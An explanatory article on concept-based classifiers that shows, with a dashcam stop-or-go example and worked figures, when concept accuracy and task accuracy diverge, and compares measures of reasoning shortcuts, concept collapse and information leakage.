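# Concept accuracy and task accuracy in concept-based models: measuring when they diverge, with disentangled, entangled and correlated concepts

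## Concept-based models and their two accuracies

A concept-based model is a classifier that first predicts a set of human-readable properties of its input, called concepts, and then computes the final label from those predictions. Given a knee x-ray, such a model might estimate how far the joint space has narrowed and whether there are bone spurs, and derive the severity of arthritis from these estimates. A radiologist can read the concept values, correct one that looks wrong and see whether the diagnosis changes. This is useful only if the output named "bone spur" tracks bone spurs, and a model can get the diagnosis right even when it doesn't. Researchers therefore score concepts and labels separately and study when the two scores diverge. One common proposal for preventing this is to disentangle the concepts, so that each learned concept depends on exactly one true concept. Disentangling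 is harder when the true concepts tend to occur together.

### The two stages

The concept extractor, $g$, maps the input $x$ to concept scores, and the head, $f$, maps those scores to a label, so the prediction is $f(g(x))$. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) showed how to build such a model from almost any image network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a loss that pulls each unit towards its annotated concept. They named the result a concept bottleneck model (CBM) because the label is meant to depend on the image only through the concept scores. Task accuracy is how well $f(g(x))$ predicts the label, and concept accuracy is how well $g(x)$ predicts the true concepts, averaged over the concepts.

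They tested the design on 36,369 knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts and a four-level severity grade, and on 11,788 bird photographs, with 112 yes-or-no attributes and 200 species. They also tested interventions, in which someone replaces a predicted concept with its correct value and recomputes the label. On the x-rays, correcting two concepts cut the root-mean-square error in the severity grade, which runs from 0 to 3, from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

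The head of a CBM has learned weights, often a single linear layer. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, by contrast, a person writes the head down as a logical rule K and only the extractor learns. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, survey several ways of doing this. In the probabilistic version, where the rule assigns one label to each combination of concepts, the probability of a label is the total probability of all the combinations that give it:

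$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} \mathbb{1}\{(c, y) \text{ satisfies } K\}\; p(c \mid x)$$

One example is the rule that a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If the extractor assigns probability 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian, and treats the two as independent, the probability of "stop" is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92.

The two families usually also differ in their training data. Koh and colleagues had concept annotations for their training images. Neuro-symbolic predictors normally learn from labels alone because annotating concepts is expensive, so only the rule connects a concept to its name. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes another group with learned heads and no concept annotations, where users have to work out afterwards what each learned concept stands for.

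### Independent, sequential and joint training

With annotations to hand, there are three standard ways to train a CBM. In independent training the head learns from the true concepts and the extractor learns from annotated images, and the two only meet at test time. In sequential training the extractor learns first, in the same way, and the head then learns from the extractor's outputs. Joint training fits both at once, by minimising

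$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

where $L_Y$ penalises wrong labels, $L_{C_j}$ penalises errors on concept $j$, and the weight λ sets how much a concept error costs. As λ goes to zero the concepts stop mattering and the model becomes an ordinary black box. As λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training. All three regimes remain in use; *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), for instance, relies on independent training for its main experiments.

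Each training method has a drawback. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) notes that an independently trained head learns from clean concepts but then receives noisy predicted ones. Sequential training removes that mismatch, but the extractor still never learns from the labels. Joint training lets the label loss reach the extractor, which can then shift the concepts towards whatever helps predict the label.

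In the bird experiments of Koh and colleagues, species error was 24.0% with independent training, 24.3% with sequential and 19.9% with joint, against 17.5% for a black box. Concept error hardly changed, at 3.4%, 3.4% and 3.1%. Joint training therefore improved task accuracy by about four points, but we can't tell from the two accuracies whether the gain came from slightly better concepts or from extra information in the scores. When the researchers passed probabilities instead of raw scores to the joint model's head, species error rose to 22.4% and interventions worked better. They suspect that the change made training harder, but the results are also consistent with the scores carrying extra information that a linear head can use more easily in raw form.

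In a knee model with λ at 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly *increased* the error. The head had adapted to scores that no longer measured the concepts they were named after, so correct values did not help.

### A car that stops for the wrong reason

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, use the driving rule to show how a model can misidentify concepts even when its head is correct. The head contains the rule, and the extractor learns from dashcam images labelled only "stop" or "go". The extractor might report every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian. Every label would still be right, because the rule treats the two alike. The labels would also be right if the extractor reported a red light for either hazard and never reported a pedestrian. More data does not help, even if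 it includes every combination of hazards, because the faulty extractors and the correct one produce the same label in each case.

Both are reasoning shortcuts, which are solutions that fit the training labels as well as possible but whose concepts differ from the ground truth. They become a problem when someone reuses the extractor in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency as long as nobody is on the road. The table covers the four possible scenes.

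| Scene | Ordinary car, any of the three extractors | Ambulance, correct concepts | Ambulance, concepts swapped | Ambulance, concepts merged into "red light" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | go | go | go | go |
| Red light only | stop | go | stop | go |
| Pedestrian only | stop | stop | **go** | **go** |
| Both | stop | stop | stop | **go** |

With the swapped extractor, the ambulance does not stop for a pedestrian on an otherwise clear road, but it waits at empty crossings. With the merged extractor, it does not stop for any pedestrian. The explanation was already false in the ordinary car, which would stop for a person with a red light as the stated reason.

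A learned head leaves more room for reasoning shortcuts. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has to decide whether two handwritten digits have an odd sum. The training data contains even–even, odd–odd and odd–even pairs, but no even–odd pairs. A model can fit all of it by mapping each even digit to 0 and each odd digit to 1, then subtracting the second value from the first: 0 − 0 = 0, 1 − 1 = 0, 1 − 0 = 1. Its concepts no longer identify the digits, and its head has learned subtraction instead of addition, so it fails on even–odd pairs, where it computes 0 − 1 = −1. This is a joint reasoning shortcut, in which the concepts, the head or both can be wrong.

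### Correlated, entangled and wrong

People often run three different problems together here, and the car helps to pull them apart.

Correlation is a property of the data. If pedestrians mostly cross while cars face a red light, the concepts "pedestrian crossing" and "red light" are correlated before a model is trained. Even a perfect extractor would produce correlated scores, so correlated scores don't prove that the model is flawed.

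Entanglement is a fact about the model: a learned concept depends on several ground-truth concepts. The merged "red light" is entangled, because it responds to lights and to people. The swapped extractor is not. Bortolotti and colleagues count concepts as disentangled when each learned one equals a single ground-truth concept up to an invertible transformation, which leaves the concepts free to trade names, or to have their values flipped so that 1 means "no red light". (The 2026 survey by Marconato and colleagues also speaks of *architectural* disentanglement, where the extractor processes each object in the input separately. That is a constraint on the wiring, and it does not guarantee that the concepts come out right.)

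A concept prediction is wrong when it differs from the true value recorded under that concept's name. If the four scenes in the table are equally common, the swapped extractor gets each concept right half the time, so its concept accuracy is 50%. The merged extractor is right about red lights in three scenes and about pedestrians in two, which averages 62.5%. The merged extractor, which is entangled, therefore scores higher than the swapped one, which is disentangled, even though exchanging two names would completely repair the swapped extractor and no renaming can repair the merged one. Correlation can also hide the swap. If pedestrians appear in a data set exactly when the light is red, only the first and last scenes occur, and the swapped extractor scores 100%.

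Disentanglement and accuracy can therefore combine in all four ways:

| | Accurate concepts | Inaccurate concepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Disentangled** | The red-light score responds to red lights only, and the pedestrian score to pedestrians only. | The two scores have traded names: each tracks one thing perfectly, but the wrong one. |
| **Entangled** | The red-light score passes 0.5 exactly when the light is red, but is 0.95 with a pedestrian in view and 0.85 without. | The red-light score fires for a red light or a pedestrian. |

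The lower left cell is the easiest to overlook. Concept accuracy usually depends only on which side of a threshold a score falls, and this score is always on the correct side. However, the head receives the exact score and can use it to detect the pedestrian.

### How the two accuracies come apart

A model can predict the right labels from the wrong concepts, as the car does. Task accuracy can't reveal this on data like the training data, and Marconato and colleagues concede in the survey that on such data it does no harm to someone who only wants accurate labels. Comparing the predicted concepts with concept annotations reveals it where annotations exist. Training on the annotations is the most direct remedy, but in the worst case it requires annotations for every combination of concepts, because a flexible enough extractor can fit the annotated combinations and still be wrong on the rest.

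A model can also predict the right labels from concept scores that are accurate but leaky. A score leaks when it carries information about the label or other concepts beyond what the ground-truth concept carries. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) stresses that high concept accuracy does not rule out leakage. Leakage can occur with or without entanglement. A red-light score whose decimals encode a pedestrian is both leaky and entangled, but it is only leaky if they encode a fallen tree, which is not on the list of concepts. An intervention that overwrites the score with 1 removes the extra information, which may make the label prediction less accurate.

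The sources disagree about which scores leak more. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) attributes leakage to soft scores (probabilities or raw network outputs), which give the head extra information to exploit. Sinha and Zhang report that hard yes-or-no concepts leak more. The claim that soft scores leak more is easier to follow, since a binary value holds at most one bit and a real number can hold far more. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) likewise treats rounding the scores to binary values as a makeshift way to limit how much information gets through.

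Accurate concepts can also produce inaccurate labels, because the list of concepts may be incomplete. A self-driving car whose only concepts are traffic lights and pedestrians will miss a fallen tree, however well it recognises those. Koh and colleagues discuss adding a side channel from the image straight to the label. This would recover the missing information, but nobody could then cleanly intervene on one concept, because the side channel may be using that concept too. A side channel can also make a model appear to have little leakage. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one architecture scores close to zero on two leakage measures only because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts.

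The head may also be too weak to compute the label from the concepts. If the label is "exactly one of these two concepts is present", a linear head given the correct concepts can get at most three of the four combinations right.

In practice it can be hard to tell which of these caused a model's mistakes. The independent and sequential bird models had a concept error of only 3.4% but still misidentified about 24% of the birds, considerably more than the black box did. An incomplete concept list or a weak head could explain this, but so could the concept errors. An error of 3.4% over 112 attributes is nearly four wrong attributes per bird, which may be enough to change the predicted species, and an average over all the concepts does not show which attributes were wrong.

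## Measures that compare predicted concepts with annotations

The bird models' 3.4% concept error is an average, so it doesn't show how the errors are spread across the birds. If errors were independent across the 112 attributes, only about 2% of the birds would have every attribute predicted correctly, but if the errors were concentrated in as few birds as possible, 96.6% would. Researchers therefore report several concept measures alongside task accuracy.

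### One hundred frames

Suppose someone annotates 100 dashcam frames to test the merged extractor, which outputs "red light" for either hazard and never outputs "pedestrian". Of these frames, 20 show only a red light, 10 only a pedestrian, 5 both and 65 neither. The car stops in all 35 frames with a hazard and goes in the other 65, so its stop accuracy is 100%.

Mean concept accuracy is the share of correct entries among all the concept predictions. For $n$ frames and $k$ concepts, with annotations $c_{ij}$ and predictions $\hat c_{ij}$, it is

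$$\mathrm{Acc}(C) = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\{\hat c_{ij} = c_{ij}\}$$

The red-light output is wrong in the 10 frames that show only a pedestrian, so its accuracy is 90%. The pedestrian output is wrong in all 15 frames with a pedestrian, so its accuracy is 85%. The mean accuracy is 87.5%, even though the model detects none of the pedestrians.

Exact match is stricter and counts a frame as correct only if every concept in it is correct. Here it is 85%, because every concept is correct in the 65 empty frames and the 20 with only a red light. It cannot exceed the accuracy of the least accurate concept. Its weakness is that one wrong attribute out of 112 counts the same as 112 wrong ones, so with a long list of concepts it can be close to zero even for a fairly good extractor.

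The F1 score of a concept combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of actual occurrences that the model detects). In terms of correct detections TP, false alarms FP and misses FN,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

The red-light output has 25 correct detections, 10 false alarms and no misses, so its F1 is 50/60, or 0.83. The pedestrian output has no correct detections, so its F1 is 0. The mean F1 is 0.42, far below the 87.5% accuracy, because F1 doesn't count correct "no" answers, so the 65 empty frames no longer raise the score.

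Macro F1 gives every class equal weight, however rare it is, but papers differ in what they count as a class. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents rsbench, a collection of tasks with known reasoning shortcuts. For its driving tasks, the paper computes one F1 for each of the 21 yes-or-no concepts and averages the results, as above. For tasks with digits, it averages over the possible values instead. If we did that here, and scored "absent" as a class alongside "present", the two concepts would get 0.88 and 0.46, with a mean of 0.67. The merged extractor's "F1(C)" could therefore be 0.42 or 0.67, depending on the convention, and a table that gives only that name doesn't show which was used. F1(Y), the corresponding score for labels, has the same ambiguity, although here it is 1 under either convention.

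### Rare concepts

An extractor that always predicts "neither" is right about red lights in 75 frames and about pedestrians in 85, so its mean concept accuracy is 80%. The merged extractor's 85% accuracy on pedestrians is therefore no better than that of a model that never predicts one. If pedestrians appeared in one frame out of 100, never predicting one would give 99% accuracy.

Comparing accuracy with that of a constant predictor can also make a useful model look bad. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) describes a model for detecting signs of pain in sheep's faces, where each region of the face is in its normal state in 86 to 89% of the annotations. The model's concept accuracy is 80.1%, below the constant predictor's 86.9%. But its balanced recall, which weights rare and common states equally, is 0.563, compared with 0.429 for the constant predictor. The model is less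 accurate on normal faces, but it detects signs of pain that the constant predictor always misses. The paper recommends reporting each concept's recall alongside its base rate and number of examples.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) includes a similar table, with precision, recall, F1 and the number of positive examples for each concept in a phishing detector. The concept "urgency", for instance, has an F1 of 0.91 and occurs in 553 of 1,000 test emails. F1 is unstable when a concept has few positive examples. With 15 pedestrian frames, one more detection raises recall by almost seven percentage points.

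*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* uses the area under the ROC curve (AUC), averaged over all concepts, instead of accuracy. The AUC is the probability that a random frame with the concept gets a higher score than a random frame without it, counting ties as half. A model that gives every frame the same score has an AUC of 0.5, however rare the concept is. But the AUC depends only on how the scores rank the frames. If the pedestrian score were 0.3 with a pedestrian in view and 0.1 otherwise, the AUC would be a perfect 1, although a model with a threshold of 0.5 would never report a pedestrian.

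### Confusion matrices and concept collapse

None of these scores shows what the model predicted instead of the right answer. A confusion matrix over concept vectors does, with a row for each true combination of concepts and a column for each predicted one. For the merged extractor it looks like this, in numbers of frames:

| True scene | Predicted: neither | Predicted: red light only | Predicted: pedestrian only | Predicted: both |
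|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 65 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red light only | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian only | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Three kinds of scene end up in the same column, and two columns are empty. Concept collapse turns the empty columns into a number. Bortolotti and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{Cls} = 1 - \frac{p}{m}$$

where $p$ is the number of concept vectors that the model ever predicts and $m$ is the size of the matrix. The merged extractor predicts two of four, so its collapse is 0.5.

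BDD-OIA, a set of real dashcam images, has 21 concepts and therefore 2,097,152 possible combinations, but only 4,572 test images. If $m$ counted every possible combination, even a perfect extractor would have a collapse above 0.99. The benchmark therefore counts only combinations that occur in the test annotations or in the model's predictions, which makes collapse depend on the test set. Without the five frames that show both hazards, $m$ falls to 3 and the collapse of the same extractor falls from 0.5 to 0.33.

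With this choice of $m$ and concepts that have fixed names, a collapse above zero always means that the model makes mistakes, because it never predicts some combination that occurs in the test set. A collapse of zero does not mean that the predictions are correct. Marconato and colleagues point out that a model which predicts 1 for every 0 and 0 for every 1 has a collapse of zero. So does a model that spreads its guesses over all the combinations. On one digit task in rsbench, a neuro-symbolic predictor had a collapse of 0.01 with an F1(C) of only 0.03. The measure is also sensitive to stray predictions, since a single frame is enough to make a column nonempty. If the merged extractor predicted "pedestrian only" once and "both" once, its collapse would drop from 0.5 to 0.

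The following table compares it on the 100 frames with the swapped extractor, which exchanges the two hazards, and with the constant answer "neither".

| | Merged | Swapped | Always "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop accuracy | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| Mean concept accuracy | 87.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Exact match | 85% | 70% | 65% |
| Mean F1 for "present" | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Concept collapse | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |

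The measures rank the extractors differently. The swapped extractor has lower mean concept accuracy than one that ignores the image, but it is the best of the three by collapse.

### Concepts without names

When the extractor and the head both learn from labels alone, the outputs have no names to show which annotation each should be compared with, so we have to match them first. In their 2025 study of learned heads, Bortolotti and colleagues compute the Pearson correlation between every annotated concept and every learned one on the test data. They then use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation, which avoids trying every ordering (3.6 million for ten digits). Finally, they compute F1(C) from the reordered annotations.

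Matching removes errors that are only differences in the order of the outputs. Each output of the swapped extractor has a correlation of 1 with the other hazard, so the algorithm exchanges their names and every concept score becomes perfect. These scores are fair if the names were arbitrary, but misleading if the head is a fixed rule, because the rule uses a particular output as "pedestrian" and an ambulance that follows the rule will act on that output.

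The definitions of a shortcut differ in the same way. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) defines a reasoning shortcut as any mapping that satisfies the rules but differs from the intended one, including the swap. When the head is learned, Bortolotti and colleagues don't count a swap as a shortcut if the head reverses it.

Whether matching also ignores swapped values depends on what it pairs. For digits, the 2025 study pairs individual values, so a model that calls every 4 an 8 and every 8 a 4 still gets a perfect score. If we instead pair whole yes-or-no concepts by their correlation, a concept with flipped values has a correlation of −1 with its true counterpart, so the algorithm will avoid that pair.

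Matching is reliable only if the learned concepts are disentangled, in which case it recovers the correspondence exactly. The merged extractor entangles two concepts in its one active output, which has a correlation of 0.79 with red lights and 0.57 with pedestrians, so the algorithm names it "red light". If 20 frames had shown only a pedestrian and 10 only a red light, the algorithm would have named the same output "pedestrian". The other output never changes, so its correlation with anything is undefined and the evaluator has to fill in a value by hand. Matching also makes the score slightly too high when annotations are few, because the algorithm picks the best pairing on the same data that the researchers use for scoring.

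### Scoring a learned head

A learned head can be wrong even if the concepts are right, so it needs a separate score. F1(β), where β is the head, measures how well the head predicts labels from true concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues reorder the annotations using the pairing from the Hungarian algorithm, feed them to the head in place of the extractor's output, and compute the F1 score of the labels it predicts.

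Suppose the merged extractor comes with a head that learned to predict "stop" whenever the red-light output is on and to ignore the other output. Together, the extractor and head are right in all 100 frames. When given the true concepts, the head wrongly predicts "go" in the 10 frames that show only a pedestrian, and its macro F1 over "stop" and "go" is 0.88. If we test each of the four concept combinations once, F1(β) is 0.73. The second score is better for judging whether the head has learned the rule, because it gives rare combinations the same weight as common ones.

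The 2025 study tests all 100 pairs of digits in this way. Its other task uses rendered scenes of two to four objects, each with 96 possible descriptions. This makes about 86 million combinations, too many to test in full, so the study samples 100 of them.

F1(β) does not measure the extractor, so a head that has learned the correct rule scores 1 even when the extractor's outputs are meaningless. The score also depends on the matching. If the concepts are entangled, a low score may only mean that the matching algorithm paired them badly.

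The phishing study runs a similar test with named concepts. Its label predictor is right about 93% of the time when given the true concepts, which *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* treats as an upper bound on task accuracy. This bound does not hold for every concept-based model, because the knee model with λ at 0.01 did slightly worse with true concepts than with predicted ones.

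### Why one number is not enough

The average of task accuracy and concept accuracy doesn't show whether a model's concepts or its head needs improving. The merged extractor, which needs better concepts, has 100% task accuracy and 87.5% concept accuracy, for an average of 93.75%. A model with perfect concepts and a weak head that gets 87.5% of the labels right has the same average, but it needs a better head.

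The difference between task accuracy and concept accuracy isn't very informative. The merged extractor has a gap of 12.5 points, but so does a model with 80% task accuracy and 67.5% concept accuracy. Equal accuracies also wouldn't mean that a model is equally good at both, because always answering "go" gets 65% of the actions right, while always answering "neither" gets 80% of the concepts right.

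Task accuracy and exact match can be equal even when the model predicts some correct labels from wrong concepts. If both are 85% on 100 frames, the model may get the label and at least one concept wrong on the same 15 frames. It may also give the right label with wrong concepts on 15 frames and the wrong label with all concepts right on 15 others. Counting the frames with a correct label and at least one wrong concept distinguishes these cases. For the merged extractor, that count is 15.

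### Labels on shifted data

Task labels can reveal a reasoning shortcut only where the concepts the model confuses lead to different actions. One way to create such cases is to keep the concepts and change the rule that maps them to actions. rsbench does this by turning the car in rendered traffic scenes into an ambulance.

The ambulance rule requires a stop in the 15 of the 100 frames that contain a pedestrian. With the merged extractor, the model predicts "drive on" in all 100 frames and has a label accuracy of 85%. With the swapped extractor, it predicts a stop at 20 empty crossings and misses the stop for 10 pedestrians, so its accuracy is 70%. The merged extractor has the higher accuracy even though it leads to more missed stops for pedestrians, so shifted labels also need a recall or F1 score for each class.

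The other way is to keep the rule and test on combinations missing from training. In the 2025 study's digit task where subtraction fits the training data, a CBM trained without concept supervision had a label F1 of 0.99 on pairs seen in training and 0.01 on new ones.

Label accuracy on shifted data cannot replace concept scores, though. It may fall because the new images look different, and it may stay high because the new rule does not depend on the concepts that the model confuses. In the ambulance test of Bortolotti and colleagues, a classifier built on CLIP, a pretrained image-and-text model, had the highest label F1 (0.81) and the lowest concept F1 (0.43) of five models.

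That concept score is uncertain. CLIP does not output the benchmark's concepts, so the researchers extracted them with TCAV, which fits a linear classifier to a network's internal activations and checks whether moving the activations in a concept's direction would raise the prediction. The paper warns that TCAV can underrate the concepts a network has learned. TCAV can also distort the collapse score, apparently in either direction. In the main text, the paper gives noise from TCAV as one reason for the low collapse of networks like CLIP, but in the appendix it warns that TCAV may exaggerate collapse.

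### What can be said without concept annotations

All the concept scores above need annotations, which are often missing. If the rule is known, researchers can still check before training whether it allows shortcuts. The countrss tool in rsbench counts the ways of mapping true concepts to predicted ones that give the right label for every combination in the training data. It writes these conditions as a logical formula and uses a solver to count the solutions. The intended mapping is one of the solutions, so a count above one means a shortcut exists.

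For three yes-or-no concepts and training data with all eight combinations, the tool counts 6 mappings if the label is the AND of the concepts and 24 if it is their XOR (true when an odd number of them are true). The 6 mappings for AND are the possible orderings of the three concepts, since their order doesn't affect the result. XOR also stays the same when any two concepts are flipped, which multiplies the number by four. With only one training example, the count for XOR rises to 192, and the count for AND rises to 48 if the example is positive and 336 if it is negative. A negative example rules out few mappings for AND because seven of the eight combinations give a negative label.

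Marconato and colleagues note that the counting tool assumes disentangled concepts, because the formula would otherwise be far too large for current solvers. For the driving rule, it would count the correct mapping and the swap, but not the merged extractor. A count of one is therefore reassuring only if something else, such as the architecture, prevents entanglement. A high count shows which shortcuts a model could learn, but a particular model may still learn the right concepts.

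Sometimes it is enough to know whether any shortcut exists. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) give an algorithm that checks whether a set of constraints leaves the intended mapping as the only solution, and prove that its answer is always correct. If other mappings remain, a second algorithm adds constraints until only the intended one is left. They also prove that the check is coNP-complete. A single alternative mapping proves that a task has shortcuts, but proving that it has none may require searching a huge number of candidates.

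Once models are trained, researchers can compare several of them. If they all predict the labels well but disagree about the concepts, at least some of them must have the concepts wrong. One way to measure the disagreement is to average the concept distributions of $r$ models and compute the entropy of the result:

$$H\Big(\frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r} p_j(C \mid x)\Big)$$

Suppose one model labels every hazard a red light and another labels every hazard a pedestrian, both with complete certainty, so each model's own predictions always have an entropy of 0. On a clear road, the two predictions match, and the entropy of their average is also 0. In each of the 35 frames with a hazard, the average puts half its weight on "red light only" and half on "pedestrian only", so its entropy is one bit.

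This works only if the models learn different shortcuts. Models with the same architecture may well all learn the same one, so their agreement doesn't rule out a shortcut. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) therefore adds a term to the training loss that encourages ensemble members to learn different concepts. Marconato and colleagues report that five to ten members are enough in practice. High entropy doesn't prove that the models learned shortcuts either, because it also rises when a blurred image leaves each model unsure what it shows.

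## Measures of what a concept score carries beyond its concept

A red-light score that is always on the correct side of 0.5, but slightly higher when a pedestrian is also in view, has perfect accuracy, F1 and AUC. To detect such a score, researchers have to measure how much information it carries and what that information is about.

### The first demonstrations

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu et al., 2021) and *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) reported that accurate concept scores can contain additional information about the label. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi et al., 2022) also studies this leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz et al., 2025) attributes the leakage in all three papers to labels that the concepts do not fully determine. The image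 then contains information about the label that the concepts lack, and training for label accuracy encourages the model to encode that information in its concept scores.

An early test for leakage gave the head only concepts unrelated to the label. If the scores for "cloudy sky" and "wet road" predict "stop" better than the true values of those concepts do, the scores must carry information beyond the concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* credits Mahinpei and colleagues with showing that even randomly generated concepts can retain information about the label.

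The same papers proposed remedies. Margeloiu and colleagues recommended training the extractor and head independently and passing only hard yes-or-no concepts between them. This lowers task accuracy because neither part can adapt to the other. Mahinpei and colleagues found that hard concepts still leak, though less than soft ones. Havasi and colleagues added a hard side channel for information missing from the concepts, and let each concept prediction depend on the others so that the model could represent correlations between concepts explicitly.

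In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) illustrate the effect with a task that has the same logic as the driving rule, where the label is 1 if at least one of two concepts is present. They compared a hard CBM with two jointly trained CBMs that pass probabilities to the head. With the concept weight λ at 1, the scores for the first concept formed separate clusters depending on the second concept and the label, although concept accuracy and F1 were practically the same as in the hard model. With λ at 0.01, the scores were distributed more like the label than like the concept.

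Concepts-task leakage occurs when a concept score carries too much information about the label, and interconcept leakage occurs when it carries too much about other concepts. Deciding what counts as too much requires a baseline, because true concepts are also informative about the label and often about each other.

### Shared information between correlated concepts

Suppose red lights and pedestrians each appear in half of the frames, and that they are both present or both absent in 80% of them. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For two balanced yes-or-no variables that agree with probability $a$, it is

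$$I = 1 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a) \text{ bits}$$

With $a = 0.8$, the two concepts share 0.278 bits. The outputs of a faithful extractor always equal the true concepts, so they also share 0.278 bits.

Now consider an extractor that always detects red lights correctly, but whose pedestrian output copies the red light in half of the frames where the two differ. Its outputs agree in 90% of frames and share 0.531 bits. The excess over the true concepts is 0.253 bits. Parisini and colleagues turn this excess into the interconcept leakage score (ICL). They first divide the information that two variables $u$ and $v$ share by the geometric mean of their entropies, where the entropy $H$ is the uncertainty about a variable before anything else is known:

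$$\tilde I(u, v) = \frac{I(u, v)}{\sqrt{H(u)\,H(v)}}$$

For true concepts $c_i, c_j$ and learned scores $\hat c_i, \hat c_j$, the leakage score is then

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\; \tilde I(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - \tilde I(c_i, c_j)\big)$$

Dividing by the entropies keeps the score between 0 and 1. It changes nothing here because a balanced yes-or-no variable has an entropy of one bit. The ICL is therefore 0.253 for the copying extractor and 0 for the faithful one. With more than two concepts, the overall ICL is the average over all pairs.

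An older measure, DCI disentanglement, has no such baseline. Eastwood and Williams introduced it in 2018 for learned representations in general. As *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* applies it, the evaluator trains a non-linear model, such as a random forest, to predict the true concepts from the learned ones. This gives a relevance $R_{ij}$ for how useful learned concept $i$ is for predicting true concept $j$. Dividing each $R_{ij}$ by the total for learned concept $i$ gives shares $P_{ij}$, and the disentanglement of that concept among $k$ concepts is

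$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} P_{ij}\log_k P_{ij}$$

A learned concept's score is 1 if it is relevant to only one true concept and 0 if it is equally relevant to all of them. The model's score is the average over its learned concepts, weighted by their total relevance. The score doesn't depend on the concepts' names, so the extractor that swaps red lights and pedestrians would score 1 if the two hazards were independent.

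With mutual information as the relevance, the faithful extractor's red-light output has a relevance of 1 for red lights and 0.278 for pedestrians. These give shares of 0.78 and 0.22, and a disentanglement of only 0.24. DCI therefore penalises an extractor that makes no mistakes, because red lights and pedestrians occur together on the road.

The size of the penalty depends on how we compute relevance. A decision tree that can use either output predicts red lights from the red-light output alone, since that output is perfect, and gives the pedestrian output no relevance. A forest of such trees would give the faithful extractor a score of 1. Many forests instead consider a random subset of the inputs at each split. If every split considers one randomly chosen output, half of the trees start with the wrong one, and the score falls to 0.32.

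### Impurity scores

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had already corrected for correlated concepts in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023). As Parisini and colleagues describe their oracle impurity score (OIS), the evaluator trains small neural networks to predict each true concept from each learned one and records how well they do, as an AUC, in a matrix $\pi(\hat c, c)$. A second matrix, $\pi(c, c)$, records how well the true concepts predict each other. The score is the size of the difference:

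$$\mathrm{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\,\big\lVert \pi(\hat c, c) - \pi(c, c) \big\rVert_F$$

The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, and the factor $2/k$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. For the faithful extractor, the two matrices are the same, so the OIS is 0. For the copying extractor, the pedestrian output predicts red lights with an AUC of 0.9, compared with 0.8 for the true pedestrian label. It predicts pedestrians with an AUC of 0.9, compared with 1 for the true label. The resulting OIS is 0.14.

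Squaring removes the sign of each difference, so OIS also rises when a learned concept carries *less* information than the true one. The third extractor in this table shows this effect. Glare makes each of its outputs wrong in 10% of frames, and the errors are independent of the concepts and of each other.

| | Faithful | Copying | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean concept accuracy | 100% | 95% | 90% |
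| Bits shared by the two outputs | 0.278 | 0.531 | 0.109 |
| ICL (lower is better) | 0 | 0.253 | 0 |
| DCI disentanglement (higher is better) | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| OIS (lower is better) | 0 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

The extractor with random errors is slightly less pure by OIS than the one that copies red lights into its pedestrian output. ICL separates them because it sets negative differences to zero. The OIS result may help to explain why *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* finds that both OIS and DCI track concept AUC across its models. Both scores may partly measure how accurate the concepts are.

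That paper also computes OIS differently, comparing relevances from a random forest instead of AUCs and summing the squared differences without taking the square root. Its formula would give 0.02 instead of 0.14 for the differences in the copying example, so OIS values from different papers may not be comparable.

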